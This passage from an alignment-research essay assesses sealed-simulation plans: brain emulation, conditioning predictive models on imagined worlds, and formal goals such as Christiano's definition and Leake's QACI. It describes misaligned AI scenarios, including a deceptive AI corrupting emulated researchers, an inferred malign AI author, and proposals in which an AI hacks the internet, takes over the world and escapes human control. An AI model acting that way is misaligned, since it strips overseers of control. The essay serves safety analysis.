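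More money would help the plan only if it saved many years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the field has room to grow. The memo acknowledges that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as the AI industry does, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but it calls spending on that scale unlikely. It estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would shorten the work remaining after AGI by only about nine days, because AI could redo most of the earlier work better.

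The alternative is to hold AI back. The memo considers a global moratorium with a constant chance h of collapsing each month. If emulation takes T months and extra funding saves Δ months, the funding makes a difference only if the moratorium collapses within the months saved:

probability that the funding matters ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

This is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. With the memo's values of 12 months for T and 0.3 months for Δ, the maximum is less than 1%.

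Those numbers are for a world where AGI already exists and is helping with the work. A moratorium that began before AGI would have to last for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It would then have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and a 46% chance of lasting 15, so research that saved five years would add ten percentage points to the chance that the moratorium lasts long enough. For someone who expects a long, early pause, emulation research is therefore a much better investment than the memo's figure suggests. However, such a pause would also give ordinary alignment researchers 15 or 20 more years, which would reduce the need for simulated time.

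### The danger of learning too much from the brain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argued that a push for emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without reproducing any person. Researchers who study the brain closely enough to copy it may learn enough to build such AI before they can emulate anyone. Bostrom feared that it could be more dangerous than AI built on purely artificial principles, since its makers might get it to work without understanding it. He also pointed out that if emulation did come first, humanity would have to survive both that transition and a later one to superintelligent AI. A defender of the sealed simulation could fairly reply that the emulated researchers would spend the interval preparing for the second transition.

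The objection about neuromorphic AI is harder to answer, and Byrnes takes the danger seriously. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he discusses why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to AGI. He distinguishes the brain's learning systems from its steering systems, which supply drives and rewards. He hopes scientists will be slow to reverse-engineer the cortex, where he thinks much of the learning happens. He favors connectomics because he thinks wiring maps would reveal more about reward and motivation than about learning algorithms, and so would help alignment more than they would help developers build powerful AI.

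That is a reasonable defence of brain mapping, but not of a finished emulation. Emulated researchers have to learn, so somebody must put the right learning rules into working software. Byrnes himself considers emulation before AGI unrealistic because he thinks any serious attempt at it would lead to an understanding of the brain. The rules might come from detailed simulations of molecules, without anybody understanding why they work. But AI developers could copy software that learns as a human does, and it would be valuable to them even if they didn't understand it.

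The memo, by contrast, estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress. According to the memo, an AI model wrote most of its appendices, including the one with this calculation, so the figure deserves little weight on its own. The figure is also for a small programme, and if the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $30 billion programme would bring AGI forward by about ten months. The general point about neuroscience is still persuasive, because AI companies are advancing quickly with language models that work very differently from brains. Neuromorphic AI would have to overtake those models to change the date of AGI, which seems less likely now than when Bostrom wrote.

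### When AI has to finish the job

Some kinds of AI, such as programs that trace neurons, can help without raising the bootstrapping objection because they aren't dangerous. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who both work on connectomics, expect AI to drive much of the field's further progress, including better models of neural circuits. If tools like these were enough, emulation could still come before AGI.

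The memo argues that they are probably not enough, because working out how neurons behave requires capabilities close to AGI, and the rest of the job would still take time afterwards. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature. The AI would then have to test the method on mice before anyone risked a human brain, and preparing the human tissue would take several weeks however many machines were available. The memo's most optimistic estimate is six months after AGI, if everything works the first time, and it describes more than a year as quite likely. Schons also doubts that AI can speed up the whole process dramatically, because many steps depend on one another and on the speed of chemical reactions.

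On this schedule, the bootstrapping objection applies in full. AGI would exist for at least six months before the first emulated researcher began to think. Ten subjective years of research at five times real speed would then take another two years. People would have to control the AGI for at least two and a half years without the researchers' answers.

Restricting this AGI to laboratory work would make some of its tasks easier for people to supervise than alignment research. For example, anyone can compare a traced neuron with the original images. The emulations' learning rules are much harder to check, because a small error might show up only after years of subjective time. A misaligned AI that chose those rules could make the emulated researchers slightly too trusting, or steer them away from certain ideas, and the seal would then keep people from correcting its work. Independent teams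 could use simpler software to derive the rules again from the raw measurements, but AGI would then exist for longer before the emulated researchers started work.

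## Predicting what researchers would write instead of simulating their brains

A good enough text predictor would make brain scans unnecessary. A user would describe a situation in which excellent alignment research exists, and the model would continue with the text most likely to appear there. Researchers call this conditioning, after the operation in probability theory of working out how likely other things are when one thing is taken as given.

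### Conditioning a model on an imagined world

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a device that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training data: people act, some write about it, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers collect part of it. Predicting such text well requires some internal model of the world behind it. Given a prompt, the language model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced those words, then continues the text accordingly. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes this as a probability distribution over worlds, from which the model returns those that fit the condition, weighted by how likely they are.

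Later events are also evidence about earlier ones. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. Similarly, if a user describes a researcher starting a project and asks for the report she writes a year later, the model has to infer what happened in between. A plan for a sealed simulation extends that gap to centuries.

Users can only condition the model on observations, though. They can supply a newspaper article reporting that a laboratory has solved alignment, but they can't make the article true in the world the model infers. A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* pointed out, and Jermyn agreed, that the same article also fits a world where the laboratory has made a mistake or where a deceptive AI has fooled it.

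Hubinger and colleagues tried a small example on a version of GPT-3.5, then a leading OpenAI model. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what a paper with that title would have contained. When they labelled the same title a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that announced a full solution but contained only generalities. The new prompt changed what the model attempted, but the model was still unable to solve alignment.

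### Two thousand years of patient research

Jermyn's "Patient Research" prompt describes a world in which humanity bans machine learning research in the year 2000. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances, and inspectors examine optimisation software as strictly as the software that flies aircraft. Governments spend 2% of GDP on alignment. The arrangement lasts for 2,000 years. People sometimes break the ban, but nobody builds a system with human-level ability in any field on a specified list.

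The prompt describes researchers in the year 4000 announcing a textbook on aligning superhuman AI, with proofs that its methods work. Others spend the next hundred years building machine proof checkers and verifying the textbook, while researchers who had no part in writing it read it independently. The prompt ends just before the textbook's contents, which the model then writes.

Jermyn recognised that 2,000 years might be too short, in which case the most likely world with such a textbook could be one where the researchers were confused or somebody had secretly built AI. He proposed generating several textbooks from different histories, comparing them, and running the proofs through checkers built in the real world. That would catch many errors, but all the textbooks would come from one model and might share its mistakes. A proof checker also can't establish that a theorem's assumptions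 hold for the AI systems people build. Hubinger and colleagues add that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI.

The proposal relies heavily on the model staying accurate however strange the prompt, as Jermyn acknowledged. He dropped that assumption in a follow-up. A model trained on real history might keep reverting to it. For example, if a prompt described a past without an industrial revolution, the model might still mention aeroplanes because they are so common in the training data. His restricted version therefore does not alter the past and conditions only on events after the training data end.

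The simplest restricted request is for a copy of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, as it will look in five years. The user can also condition on researchers giving more attention to the problems that now seem most important, or ask for an essay written five years from now about what the field should have worked on instead. Running many such requests in parallel helps if alignment divides into separate problems, but each result still contains only five years of serial research.

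Jermyn rejected the obvious way to get more research, which is to condition on the five years of results already existing today and ask for the next five. If five years of research appeared overnight, the most likely explanation would be a powerful AI. He preferred to delay AI in the predicted world. The user might first condition on the United States banning exports of designs for machine-learning chips, which would set manufacturing back a few years. The user would then look for small, plausible changes that lead to a civilisation that doesn't want AI at all, such as a religion that teaches that only human work has dignity. This could allow thousands of years of research, but the delay would have to come first, because a sudden change in everyone's values would itself suggest that an AI was manipulating people.

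Even five years may be hard to get. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tended to write as if from the present even when they told it otherwise. When asked whether newspaper excerpts were genuine, a related model often accepted an excerpt with an earlier date but rejected the same excerpt with a date after 2022. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, so the evidence is weak, and these models are now old. Developers could train a model on text in date order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text, or attach a date and web address to every document. Neither method gives the model practice at predicting centuries ahead.

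### Whether the model has to do the centuries of work

One reader of Jermyn's first proposal asked why the model would simulate anything. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. The reader argued that if the model works through 2,000 years of events, it needs an enormous computation, or else its story will diverge badly from what would really have happened. The reader added that if the long history only primes the model before it writes, asking for the textbook this way is no safer than asking for it directly.

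Jermyn replied that he was using "simulation" loosely. He imagined a model that represents human thinking in detail, along with basic facts about the physical world, such as that bodies are fragile, without simulating any cells. He also pointed out that asking a language model directly might not produce a truthful answer, even if the model could give one, because it predicts the next piece of text.

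That is a good reason to write prompts carefully, but it doesn't resolve the second half of the dilemma. The two GPT-3.5 papers show that a prompt can determine whether a model tries to answer, but a prompt can't supply a proof the model is unable to find. If the textbook contains a real solution, something has to discover it, either during training or while the model writes. The 2,000 years are only described in the prompt, so a model that could write the correct textbook straight after reading it would already be better at alignment than any living researcher.

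A third possibility is for the model to write out the history, producing each researcher's notes, then her colleagues' replies, then the next year's notes, and so on to the textbook. Each step would need only the ability to do a little more research, and the total computation, as estimated earlier, could be modest. Hubinger and colleagues see step-by-step reasoning as a way to divide one hard prediction into many easier ones and give the model more computation to work with. They also think predictors will need it to be competitive. The best version of the plan therefore still has the model do the centuries of research, but in text.

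This version makes the plan much easier to assess, because someone could start by predicting a month of research and check whether it is any good. The predictor would also be an automated researcher, which its owners could use for other purposes.

### Why prediction can be harder than research

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it, so a model that produces a researcher's notes by predicting them may need more than the researcher's ability. Language models are trained to predict text by many people, whose knowledge and experiences the models can't see, and doing that perfectly would take far more intelligence than any of the writers had.

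Suppose a researcher multiplies two prime numbers and writes "8,633 is the product of 89 and 97." She only had to multiply, but a model that has read only as far as "8,633 is the product of" has to find the factors to predict the rest. This is only a little harder when the numbers are small. With primes of several hundred digits, multiplying is still easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time.

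A scientist with patience and equipment can run an experiment for three months and report that the effect was 14%, but a predictor must get that number without running the experiment. Research papers contain many such results, and a sealed simulation made of text would face this problem constantly. Whenever a predicted researcher trains a model to test an idea, the predictor must either guess the result or stop while real computers run the experiment. If it guesses, the predicted researchers will spend the following years building on made-up evidence.

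The best reply is that the plan doesn't need perfect prediction. Training scores a model by the probability it gave to the text that came next. In the example with small primes, a model that can't factor might give the right answer a probability of one in twenty. That adds an error of about log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, out of the hundreds or thousands of bits in a page of prose. Such a model could still learn to reason well. It could also write a good example of its own by first choosing two primes in notes that the reader never sees, then multiplying them as the researcher did.

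The reply works for mathematics and conceptual argument. A predictor can carry out the steps in the order a person would, and then it needs about as much ability as the person. The reply works less well for experiments, because a predictor can't find out how a new model would behave in training just by taking more hidden notes. Yudkowsky therefore shows that training can push a predictor's abilities past the human level, but not that the plan has to wait for a predictor that strong. A defender of the plan still has to explain where the experimental results will come from.

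### How closely models match particular people

A user who trusts certain researchers also wants the predictions to reflect those researchers' judgment. Experiments have tested this kind of prediction for short answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered questions in each person's place. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the model matched about 69% of people's answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model did 85% as well as they did. It did less well on economic games, where players decide how to share or risk money. Its correlation with people's choices was 0.66, adjusted in the same way for their own inconsistency.

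Later work was less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) compared members of an American survey panel with "digital twins", simulations built from detailed data about each person, across 19 studies. The twins' answers were 75% accurate, but the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low because most people give similar answers to many questions, so a model can score well by guessing the typical answer. Simulations based only on age, sex and similar facts were just as accurate. The detailed data did improve the correlation, so the twins captured a little about individuals.

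The closest thing to a test on an expert involved the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings and asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. They then showed people Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model. Twenty-five experts on his work picked out the real answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so even a fairly weak model fooled specialists about half the time. But the model only had to write short passages that sounded like Dennett, on subjects he had written about for decades. The study didn't test whether it could produce a new argument that Dennett would have accepted after a year's thought.

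Newer models would probably do better on all three tests. Even so, the scores are hard to apply to a sealed simulation. Under the definition of fidelity given earlier, the simulation's output only has to be about as valuable as the real researchers' would be, and a predicted researcher could answer half of a survey differently from her original and still do excellent mathematics. The low correlations matter more if the plan depends on whose judgement it uses, such as when the researchers must decide what an AI should value. A twin that falls back on typical answers would then replace the chosen person's judgement with the model's prediction of an average person's.

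No experiment has followed a predicted person for even one year of research, so any figure for centuries is a guess. But a simulation that long would need a very low error rate. If each subjective year carries a probability e of a serious error that nobody inside the simulation ever corrects, the chance of reaching year n without one is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, a five-year simulation succeeds 95% of the time and a 500-year one less than 1% of the time. Cutting e to 0.1% raises the 500-year figure to 61%, but the figure for Jermyn's 2,000 years is only about 14%.

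Real research communities correct mistakes, often after decades, and e includes only the ones they never find. Predicted researchers may be worse at finding mistakes. Human colleagues disagree partly because they have different educations and temperaments, while a thousand predicted colleagues would all come from one model. If that model slightly favours agreement, or tends to accept a certain kind of bad proof, all thousand will have the same bias. A systematic error in an emulated brain raises a similar worry, but here every researcher would certainly have the error.

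A better test than a survey would be to train a model only on text from before some date, have it write the next five years of alignment research, and compare the result with what researchers actually produced. Experts could judge whether the predicted work was correct and whether it had found the same important problems or equally important ones, since an exact match would be too much to expect. Failure within five years would be good evidence against any longer plan, though success would be little evidence about predictions for year 400.

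### Why longer spans make an AI author more likely

A predictor that models researchers very accurately can still predict text from the wrong writer. Conditioning on better text makes better writers more likely, and the best writer may be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of someone finding an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 they would have credited exceptional human players, but in 2022 a computer would almost certainly have played it.

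The danger they have in mind is that the model infers a misaligned superintelligence behind the text. Asked for a complete solution to alignment dated one year from now, the model has to compare two unlikely explanations. Researchers might suddenly have succeeded, or an AI might have published a false solution in order to manipulate its readers. Let H be the probability that people produce the text by ordinary work, and A the probability that a malign AI exists and produces it. Given the text, the probability that the AI wrote it is:

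A / (A + H)

Suppose A is one in 1,000, an invented figure. If the user asks for ordinary progress and H is one in ten, the chance that an AI is the author is about 1%. If the user asks for a full solution by next year and H is one in 10,000, that chance rises to 91%. A hardly changes between the two cases because Hubinger and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could fake whatever the prompt describes. A therefore limits how unlikely a request can safely be. They think A could be quite high by the time anyone has a good enough predictor, if only because of uncertainty about what other laboratories have built.

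A longer span makes H larger, since people have more time to find the solution. It also gives everyone in the predicted world more time to build a dangerous AI. If the chance of that were 2% each year, the chance that it had happened would be about 10% after five years and 64% after fifty. Patient Research tries to prevent it with a ban, but keeping the total risk below 10% for 2,000 years would require a yearly risk of no more than about one in 19,000. The prompt states that no breach of the ban produced a system with human-level abilities, but a hidden AI could have falsified all the records to show this.

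A commenter on Jermyn's proposal feared that the most likely world meeting such strange conditions would be one where an AI had already taken over and was deliberately making things look strange. Jermyn asked why that would be more likely than people having done something odd. The answer depends on the model's own probabilities, which nobody can read reliably. In his follow-up, though, Jermyn treated asking for very unlikely worlds and asking for the distant future as the two main ways to get a deceptive AI by accident.

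Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to lower the risk:

- The user could condition on a disaster that stops AI development, such as a solar flare, the destruction of chip factories, or even a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survive. This lowers the chance that someone builds an AI later, but leaves the chance that one already exists.
- Developers could train only on older text, from a time when a hidden superintelligence was much less plausible. They would lose a great deal of training data. If they kept the recent data and asked about a changed past instead, the model might treat the conflict with real history as a sign of fiction or manipulation. The paper suggests that very long spans could become possible if models handled such pasts well.
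- Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model never predicts any. The cleaning would have to be nearly perfect, and an AI in the predicted world could still get people to write what it wanted.
- The user could split the problem and run many short predictions. But if each has an independent chance p of an AI author, one will probably turn up within about 1/p runs, and the user can't feed one run's results into the next without suggesting an AI.

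The last point is a particular problem for a model that writes the history out step by step, because it reads its own earlier text before producing more. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short article on the future of AI, and the article ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it. When they asked for the author's name at the top instead, the model gave "Sophia". They note that later training may have influenced the answer, but the article was only a few paragraphs long. A thousand-year record would give a much better model billions of words in which to recognise its own style, and once it did, it would be predicting what an AI would write next.

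That needn't be catastrophic, since the AI it predicts might be harmless. But the argument that the plan is safer than asking an AI for help depended on the text coming from people, and it gets weaker the longer the simulation runs. Whether a predictor with no goals of its own is safe is a separate question.

### Whether such a model comes too late

One commenter on Jermyn's restricted version doubted that the plan could be ready in time. The commenter wrote that AI that threatens human survival will probably exist before any model is good enough to simulate an alternative history for 1,000 years. More modest schemes, which divide research into smaller pieces, seemed more realistic to the commenter.

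Jermyn replied that generative models were far ahead of nearly everything else in general ability and attracted most of the effort, so he expected them still to be the leading systems when AI became that dangerous. Extending short histories to long ones also depended partly on more computing power, and good results on short spans might persuade people to pay for it. The computation needed might even grow more slowly than the span. A model that works through events step by step needs twice the computation for twice the time, but a more sophisticated one could take shortcuts. He conceded that the dangerous model might still come first, and said he wasn't confident either way.

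His prediction about generative models has held up well, since the leading systems of 2026 grew out of language models, but it helps the plan less than he hoped. If the best predictors are also the most capable AI systems, the first model that can carry on good research for a simulated century is likely to be among the first that could be dangerous. His point about the computation required is sound, but computation looks like a smaller problem than this danger. Shortcuts also bring back the dilemma about who does the work, because a model that skips fifty years of research must be able to find the results without that research.

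Hubinger and colleagues have the smaller aim of getting predictors to do what a group of very capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, for which they suggest five years. They hope that the first transformative language models will be below that level, so that careful conditioning can draw out everything those models can do and help align the next generation. Above that level, asking for better work practically guarantees that the model will predict what an AI would write. They largely concede premise 2 of the bootstrapping objection, since the outer AI in their plan may itself be transformative, and their case depends on using it safely for a while. They also give up the centuries of research, so the plan becomes a way to get a few extra years of research out of each generation of AI, which is close to iterative alignment.

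They split competitiveness into two questions. The first is whether a developer could build the predictor for about the same cost as a rival system. In 2023 they thought so, because training on text used most of the computing and seemed to produce something like a predictor. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for useful behaviour, might merely select certain predictions or might turn the model into something else. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so a developer who needs a pure predictor may have to give up methods that make rival systems better.

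It is also unclear whether the finished predictor would be as useful as its rivals. A model restricted to predicting people has to plan its work as people would, even though its strengths may be quite different from theirs. It might be far better than a person at checking algebra and far worse at remembering last month's discussion, and an unrestricted model could plan around those differences. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem. The user could condition on people with the model's own strengths and weaknesses, but a description of such people would sound increasingly like a description of an AI.

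A critic of conditioning argued that it could delay help with safety research. Suppose one generation of models, used without restrictions, could make that research ten times faster. If careful conditioning wastes part of that ability, developers have to wait for a later generation to get the same help, and the later models are more dangerous because they are more capable. In the meantime, every developer, including those with no interest in predicting alignment researchers, would also have to leave the earlier models' full abilities unused.

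## Giving a superintelligent AI the simulation as its goal

A team that uses emulation or prediction has to obtain the researchers' conclusions before it can build an AI that acts on them. With a formal goal, the team builds the AI first. The AI then acts on its best guess about what the simulated researchers would decide and improves that guess as it learns more.

The general approach is called indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. People then only have to write down a procedure for finding out what they value, rather than the values themselves.

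### Pursuing a result that nobody has computed

Let P be the program that contains the simulated researchers, and let its output be a utility function U, which gives every possible world w a number for how good it is. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for instance, U(w) is how good the writer would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

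choose a to maximise E[U(w) | a], where U = the output of P

The AI is uncertain about which world will follow from its action and about what P would output, so the expectation has to cover both.

In an invented example, the AI needs a site for a data centre and can either clear a forest or build in a desert. It estimates a 70% chance that the researchers would value the forest. Clearing the forest scores 0.2 if they would and 0.9 if they wouldn't, while the desert scores 0.8 in both cases. The forest site has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, so the AI builds in the desert. If later evidence lowers the 70% to 5%, the forest site's expected utility rises to 0.865 and the AI clears the trees. The AI never runs P, so how well it behaves depends on how accurately it predicts P's output.

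### A person with an unlimited computer

Christiano's 2012 definition begins with a recording of a real person's brain. H is the mathematical model of a brain that an exhaustive search would find to explain the recording. Nobody could carry out this search, but the definition only has to state it. T is an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory. According to a reply beneath *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would be precise enough to define T.

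H then sits at a terminal connected to T and can take as long as necessary. Christiano expected H to begin by creating a pleasant place to work and a community to share it, either from copies of H or from people found in simulations of worlds like Earth. The definition needs some protection against accidents, because a single program that never finishes could freeze the terminal forever. The definition could stop any program that runs for more than a million years, but the researchers will eventually want to run longer computations than any fixed limit allows. Christiano thought complete protection against such accidents was impossible.

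In this version the final output is a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. Nothing in the outside world can reach H or T, but the researchers have enough computing power to simulate the outside world, including the AI and everything it does. They can output a high number if it has behaved well and a low one if it hasn't, so an AI that understands this has a reason to behave well. One participant in the discussion compared the arrangement to a trade between parties who can't meet. The AI uses its power over our world as the researchers want, in exchange for a high number, which is all it cares about.

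So the researchers have to study an AI that has a strong incentive to influence them. The same discussion raised the possibility of the AI getting them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The seal keeps the AI out at first, so the danger begins only when the researchers simulate it. They can delay that until they know how to do it safely, but nothing in the definition makes them wait, so this depends on their patience and judgement.

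The researchers' situation might also change what they value. Once they found themselves using an infinitely powerful computer, they would realise they were hypothetical. Christiano admitted that this discovery would change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another participant pointed out that if human values are partly selfish, the researchers might tell the AI to benefit them instead of the living people who built it.

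Christiano described the result as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He wanted a definition exact enough for people to raise exact objections, and it succeeded in that respect.

### Turning the world into hardware

Tamsin Leake, who later co-founded the research organisation Orthogonal, proposed a version in 2022 in which the AI does run the program. Leake called it an insulated goal-program. The work is to write a program worth running and to build an AI whose only goal is to run it unaltered. The program might contain researchers who solve alignment in their own time, or a virtual world for people to live in.

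The program is insulated from the AI because it is deterministic, meaning every step follows from its starting state. The AI can't influence what happens inside, and it gains nothing from running altered versions, which would use computation without counting towards its goal. The people who write the program therefore don't have to defend it against a superintelligence trying to bring about a particular result.

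The AI would try to get as much hardware as it could, and Leake expected it to destroy everything in the physical world and convert the matter into computers. Leake accepted that outcome, provided that people, or at least their values, survived inside the program. Ideally, the program's input would include the state of the world before the AI changed it, which might allow the program to recreate Earth. There was also a strategic reason to accept the loss, since a careful team that builds a harmless AI may only delay disaster until another company builds a dangerous one six months later. This AI would leave nobody able to build another.

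A critic of the proposal objected that anyone with a good enough imitation of a person to put in the program could instead have many copies of it work together to judge an AI's actions. This would produce an aligned AI without turning the world into hardware. The objection seems right if the program contains only researchers, since they could be useful without the planet being converted. It has less force if the program is supposed to become everyone's home, but then people would have to accept their own physical destruction and trust a program that nobody has been able to test.

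### Finding a person through a data file

Leake then looked for a way to specify a researcher without a brain recording. QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, identifies the person through files on her computer. "Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened if one of those files had been different. In Leake's illustration, the procedure works like this:

1. The user runs a program that creates a gigabyte of random data. Leake calls this file the question.
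2. After a fixed period, such as a day, the user saves another file, the answer. The two files together mark a person and a stretch of time.
3. The user starts the AI. Its goal depends on what the answer file would have contained if the question file had held the words "what should the utility function be?" followed by blank spaces.
4. In that imagined case, the user reads the message and works on it for a day. She doesn't finish, so she writes down her progress and a formula that calls for another interval, with her notes as the new question.
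5. In the next imagined interval, she reads those notes, improves on them and passes them on. The chain ends when one of her answers is an actual utility function, which the AI then tries to maximise.

At one day per interval, 500 years of research would take about 182,500 intervals. Each begins at the same moment, so the user never ages, but she knows nothing of earlier intervals except what is in the notes. A gigabyte holds roughly 160 million words, far more than she could read in a day, and she also needs time to add to them. One reader doubted that a person who kept losing her memory could solve alignment even in unlimited time. Leake suggested several ways to enlarge the scheme, including longer intervals, a network of intervals instead of a chain, and more people working together.

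The random data makes it extremely unlikely that the same file exists anywhere else by chance. It also means the AI doesn't have to learn about the user from the file itself. The AI can watch her, ask her questions or scan her brain, because all of these provide evidence about what she would have written. It can't change what she would have written, because the day in question was over before the AI started running.

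In a comment on its strategy, Orthogonal compared giving an AI the simulation as its goal with giving it the goal of making diamonds. For the diamond goal, someone has to define a diamond in terms of physics, in a way that still works if the AI discovers that physics is very different from what people thought. Orthogonal thinks this is harder than alignment, and that a data file linked to a person is an easier target.

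Leake and Persson wrote out the whole goal as mathematics. Their formula covers every universe that a certain kind of idealised quantum computer could generate, with more weight on simpler ones. To locate the question in a universe, it uses pairs of programs. One program reads the file out of a complete description of the world, and its partner puts a different file in the same place. The formula favours pairs that are simple and fast and that leave the rest of history nearly unchanged. It then looks for the answer file in the future of the altered world. With most of the detail removed, the score of an action a is:

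Score(a) = Σ w(h) × u_h(a), summed over every hypothesis h

Here h is a hypothesis about which universe contains the files and where they are, w(h) is its weight, and u_h is the scoring rule that the user's answers would produce if h were true. No physical computer could calculate this sum, so Leake and Persson assume an AI that makes "a high-expected-score guess". They define the AI's goal but represent the AI itself as a symbol in the last line, without specifying how to build it.

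The sum also includes hypotheses in which the files are a trap. A reader suggested that aliens could stage the whole scene, including the random file, so that their answer, rather than the user's, would influence the AI. Leake wasn't confident that the file's uniqueness would prevent this. In a later post under the forum name carado, Leake called malign influences of this kind on the weights "a strong crux" in the design of such goals.

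Other failures could begin inside the chain. A reader imagined the user getting hit by a truck, or spilling coffee on the keyboard so that the AI reads rubbish as a formula. Leake proposed asking a thousand slightly different versions of the question at each step and filtering out damaged answers. But the imagined world also contains everyone else who is building AI that day. If one of them succeeds, a hostile AI could realise that it is in a simulation and write its own answer. Leake conceded that it could hack all thousand users and that the plan depended on this never happening. If the intervals failed independently, each one's chance of failure would have to stay below about one in 1.7 million for a 90% chance that all 182,500 would succeed.

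Counterfactual Civilization Simulation tries to avoid that risk by removing the rest of the modern world. It starts from the puzzle of how to save the world with a perfect model of physics and a computer that can finish any finite calculation instantly. The proposal was to gather trusted researchers in a marked area, along with farms, laboratories and enough people to sustain a population. The computer would find this area in its model and place it on a simulated Earth of about two billion years ago. The settlers could build a civilisation that took AI risk seriously, delay AI for as long as they liked, and send back instructions once they had solved alignment. If a hundred years passed without enough radio signals leaving the planet, the simulation would stop and report an error.

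The author later noticed the resemblance to QACI and proposed using the simulation as a formal goal, without expecting the AI to run it. The AI would need to evaluate only one history instead of a long chain of intervals. But the goal would have to include laws of physics accurate enough to simulate people on Earth, possibly for billions of years, whereas QACI leaves the AI to work out the physics. The author judged the scheme safer than QACI but harder to specify.

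### What the formal goal does to the bootstrapping objection

A formal goal can define the simulation without anyone having to run it first. The definition can refer to the most detailed emulation in the earlier table, or even to a computation that is physically impossible. The AI can then decide how much detail it needs. For some decisions, it may be enough to know that the researchers are human and do not want humanity wiped out.

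So premise 1 of the objection, that the plan needs a system able to run or faithfully approximate the simulation, is too strong for this route, because the AI can start with a crude approximation. But the plan does need a superintelligence that reliably pursues the goal its makers wrote down, which is at least as demanding. The builders have to deliberately create the most dangerous kind of AI before they receive any answer from the researchers.

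In Leake's illustration of QACI, the user launches an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. It still has only a vague idea of its goal, but it infers that some person's wishes probably determine the goal and that this person would dislike needless destruction. It then hacks its way across the internet and takes over the world before almost any of the alignment research has been done. It may build nanobots, and it turns large uninhabited areas into computing hardware and scans the user's brain. With the extra computing power and data, it makes better guesses about her first day's answer, then about the answers that follow.

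Orthogonal accepts this order of events. In its statement of strategy, it argues that the AI has to leave human control and improve itself enormously to save the world. It therefore wants a goal that is aligned from some point onwards, and dislikes methods that work only up to a certain level of ability. Methods that point to human concepts inside an AI's model of the world could stop working when the AI learns better concepts, but a mathematical expression would keep its meaning. This is a good argument for an exact goal if the AI already pursues goals in the intended way. The argument doesn't help with building such an AI, a task Orthogonal treats as a separate part of its programme.

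Existing training methods offer little help, because developers usually reward actions that they can score, and nobody can calculate U to score an action against it. They could train the AI on formal goals simple enough to calculate and hope that it would then pursue U in the same way. But the AI might have learnt some other habit that gave the same results on the simple goals, and for U the developers would have no correct answers to check it against. In a later exchange about his idea, Christiano agreed that no known technique could produce an AI with such an abstract goal. He thought the approach should be "at best plan B", for use if methods with more direct feedback failed.

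A critic of the insulated goal-program wrote that nobody knows how to build an AI motivated to run a given program. Another researcher replied that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents, already expresses goals in terms of which programs run, but called this a solution only "to a 0th approximation". The critic also doubted whether people have final goals that a powerful optimiser could safely pursue. Reflection might keep producing better guides to action without ever reaching a utility function, in which case P would never give the output the AI is waiting for.

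### Power before understanding

An AI may become able to take power before it can reason about a goal as abstract as this one. Christiano later called this a basic concern about his 2012 definition and credited a critic who had raised it at the time. To take over a data centre, an AI has to understand computer security and perhaps how to deceive a few employees, whereas to predict P it has to work out that a large block of numbers in its goal describes a brain, what a person with that brain would do with an infinite computer, and what a society of such people would conclude after thousands of years.

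Christiano originally hoped that an AI as clever as a person could draw some useful conclusions about U, because people already can. For example, people can see that the researchers would almost certainly disapprove of torture, so the AI should be able to see it too. A critic tested this with a thought experiment in which the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the brain recording instead of the recording itself. A hash is a short code that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition could include a search through every possible recording until one matched the hash. U would be the same as before, and people who knew where the hash came from could still say that torture was probably bad, but an AI with only the formula would have no way to find this out.

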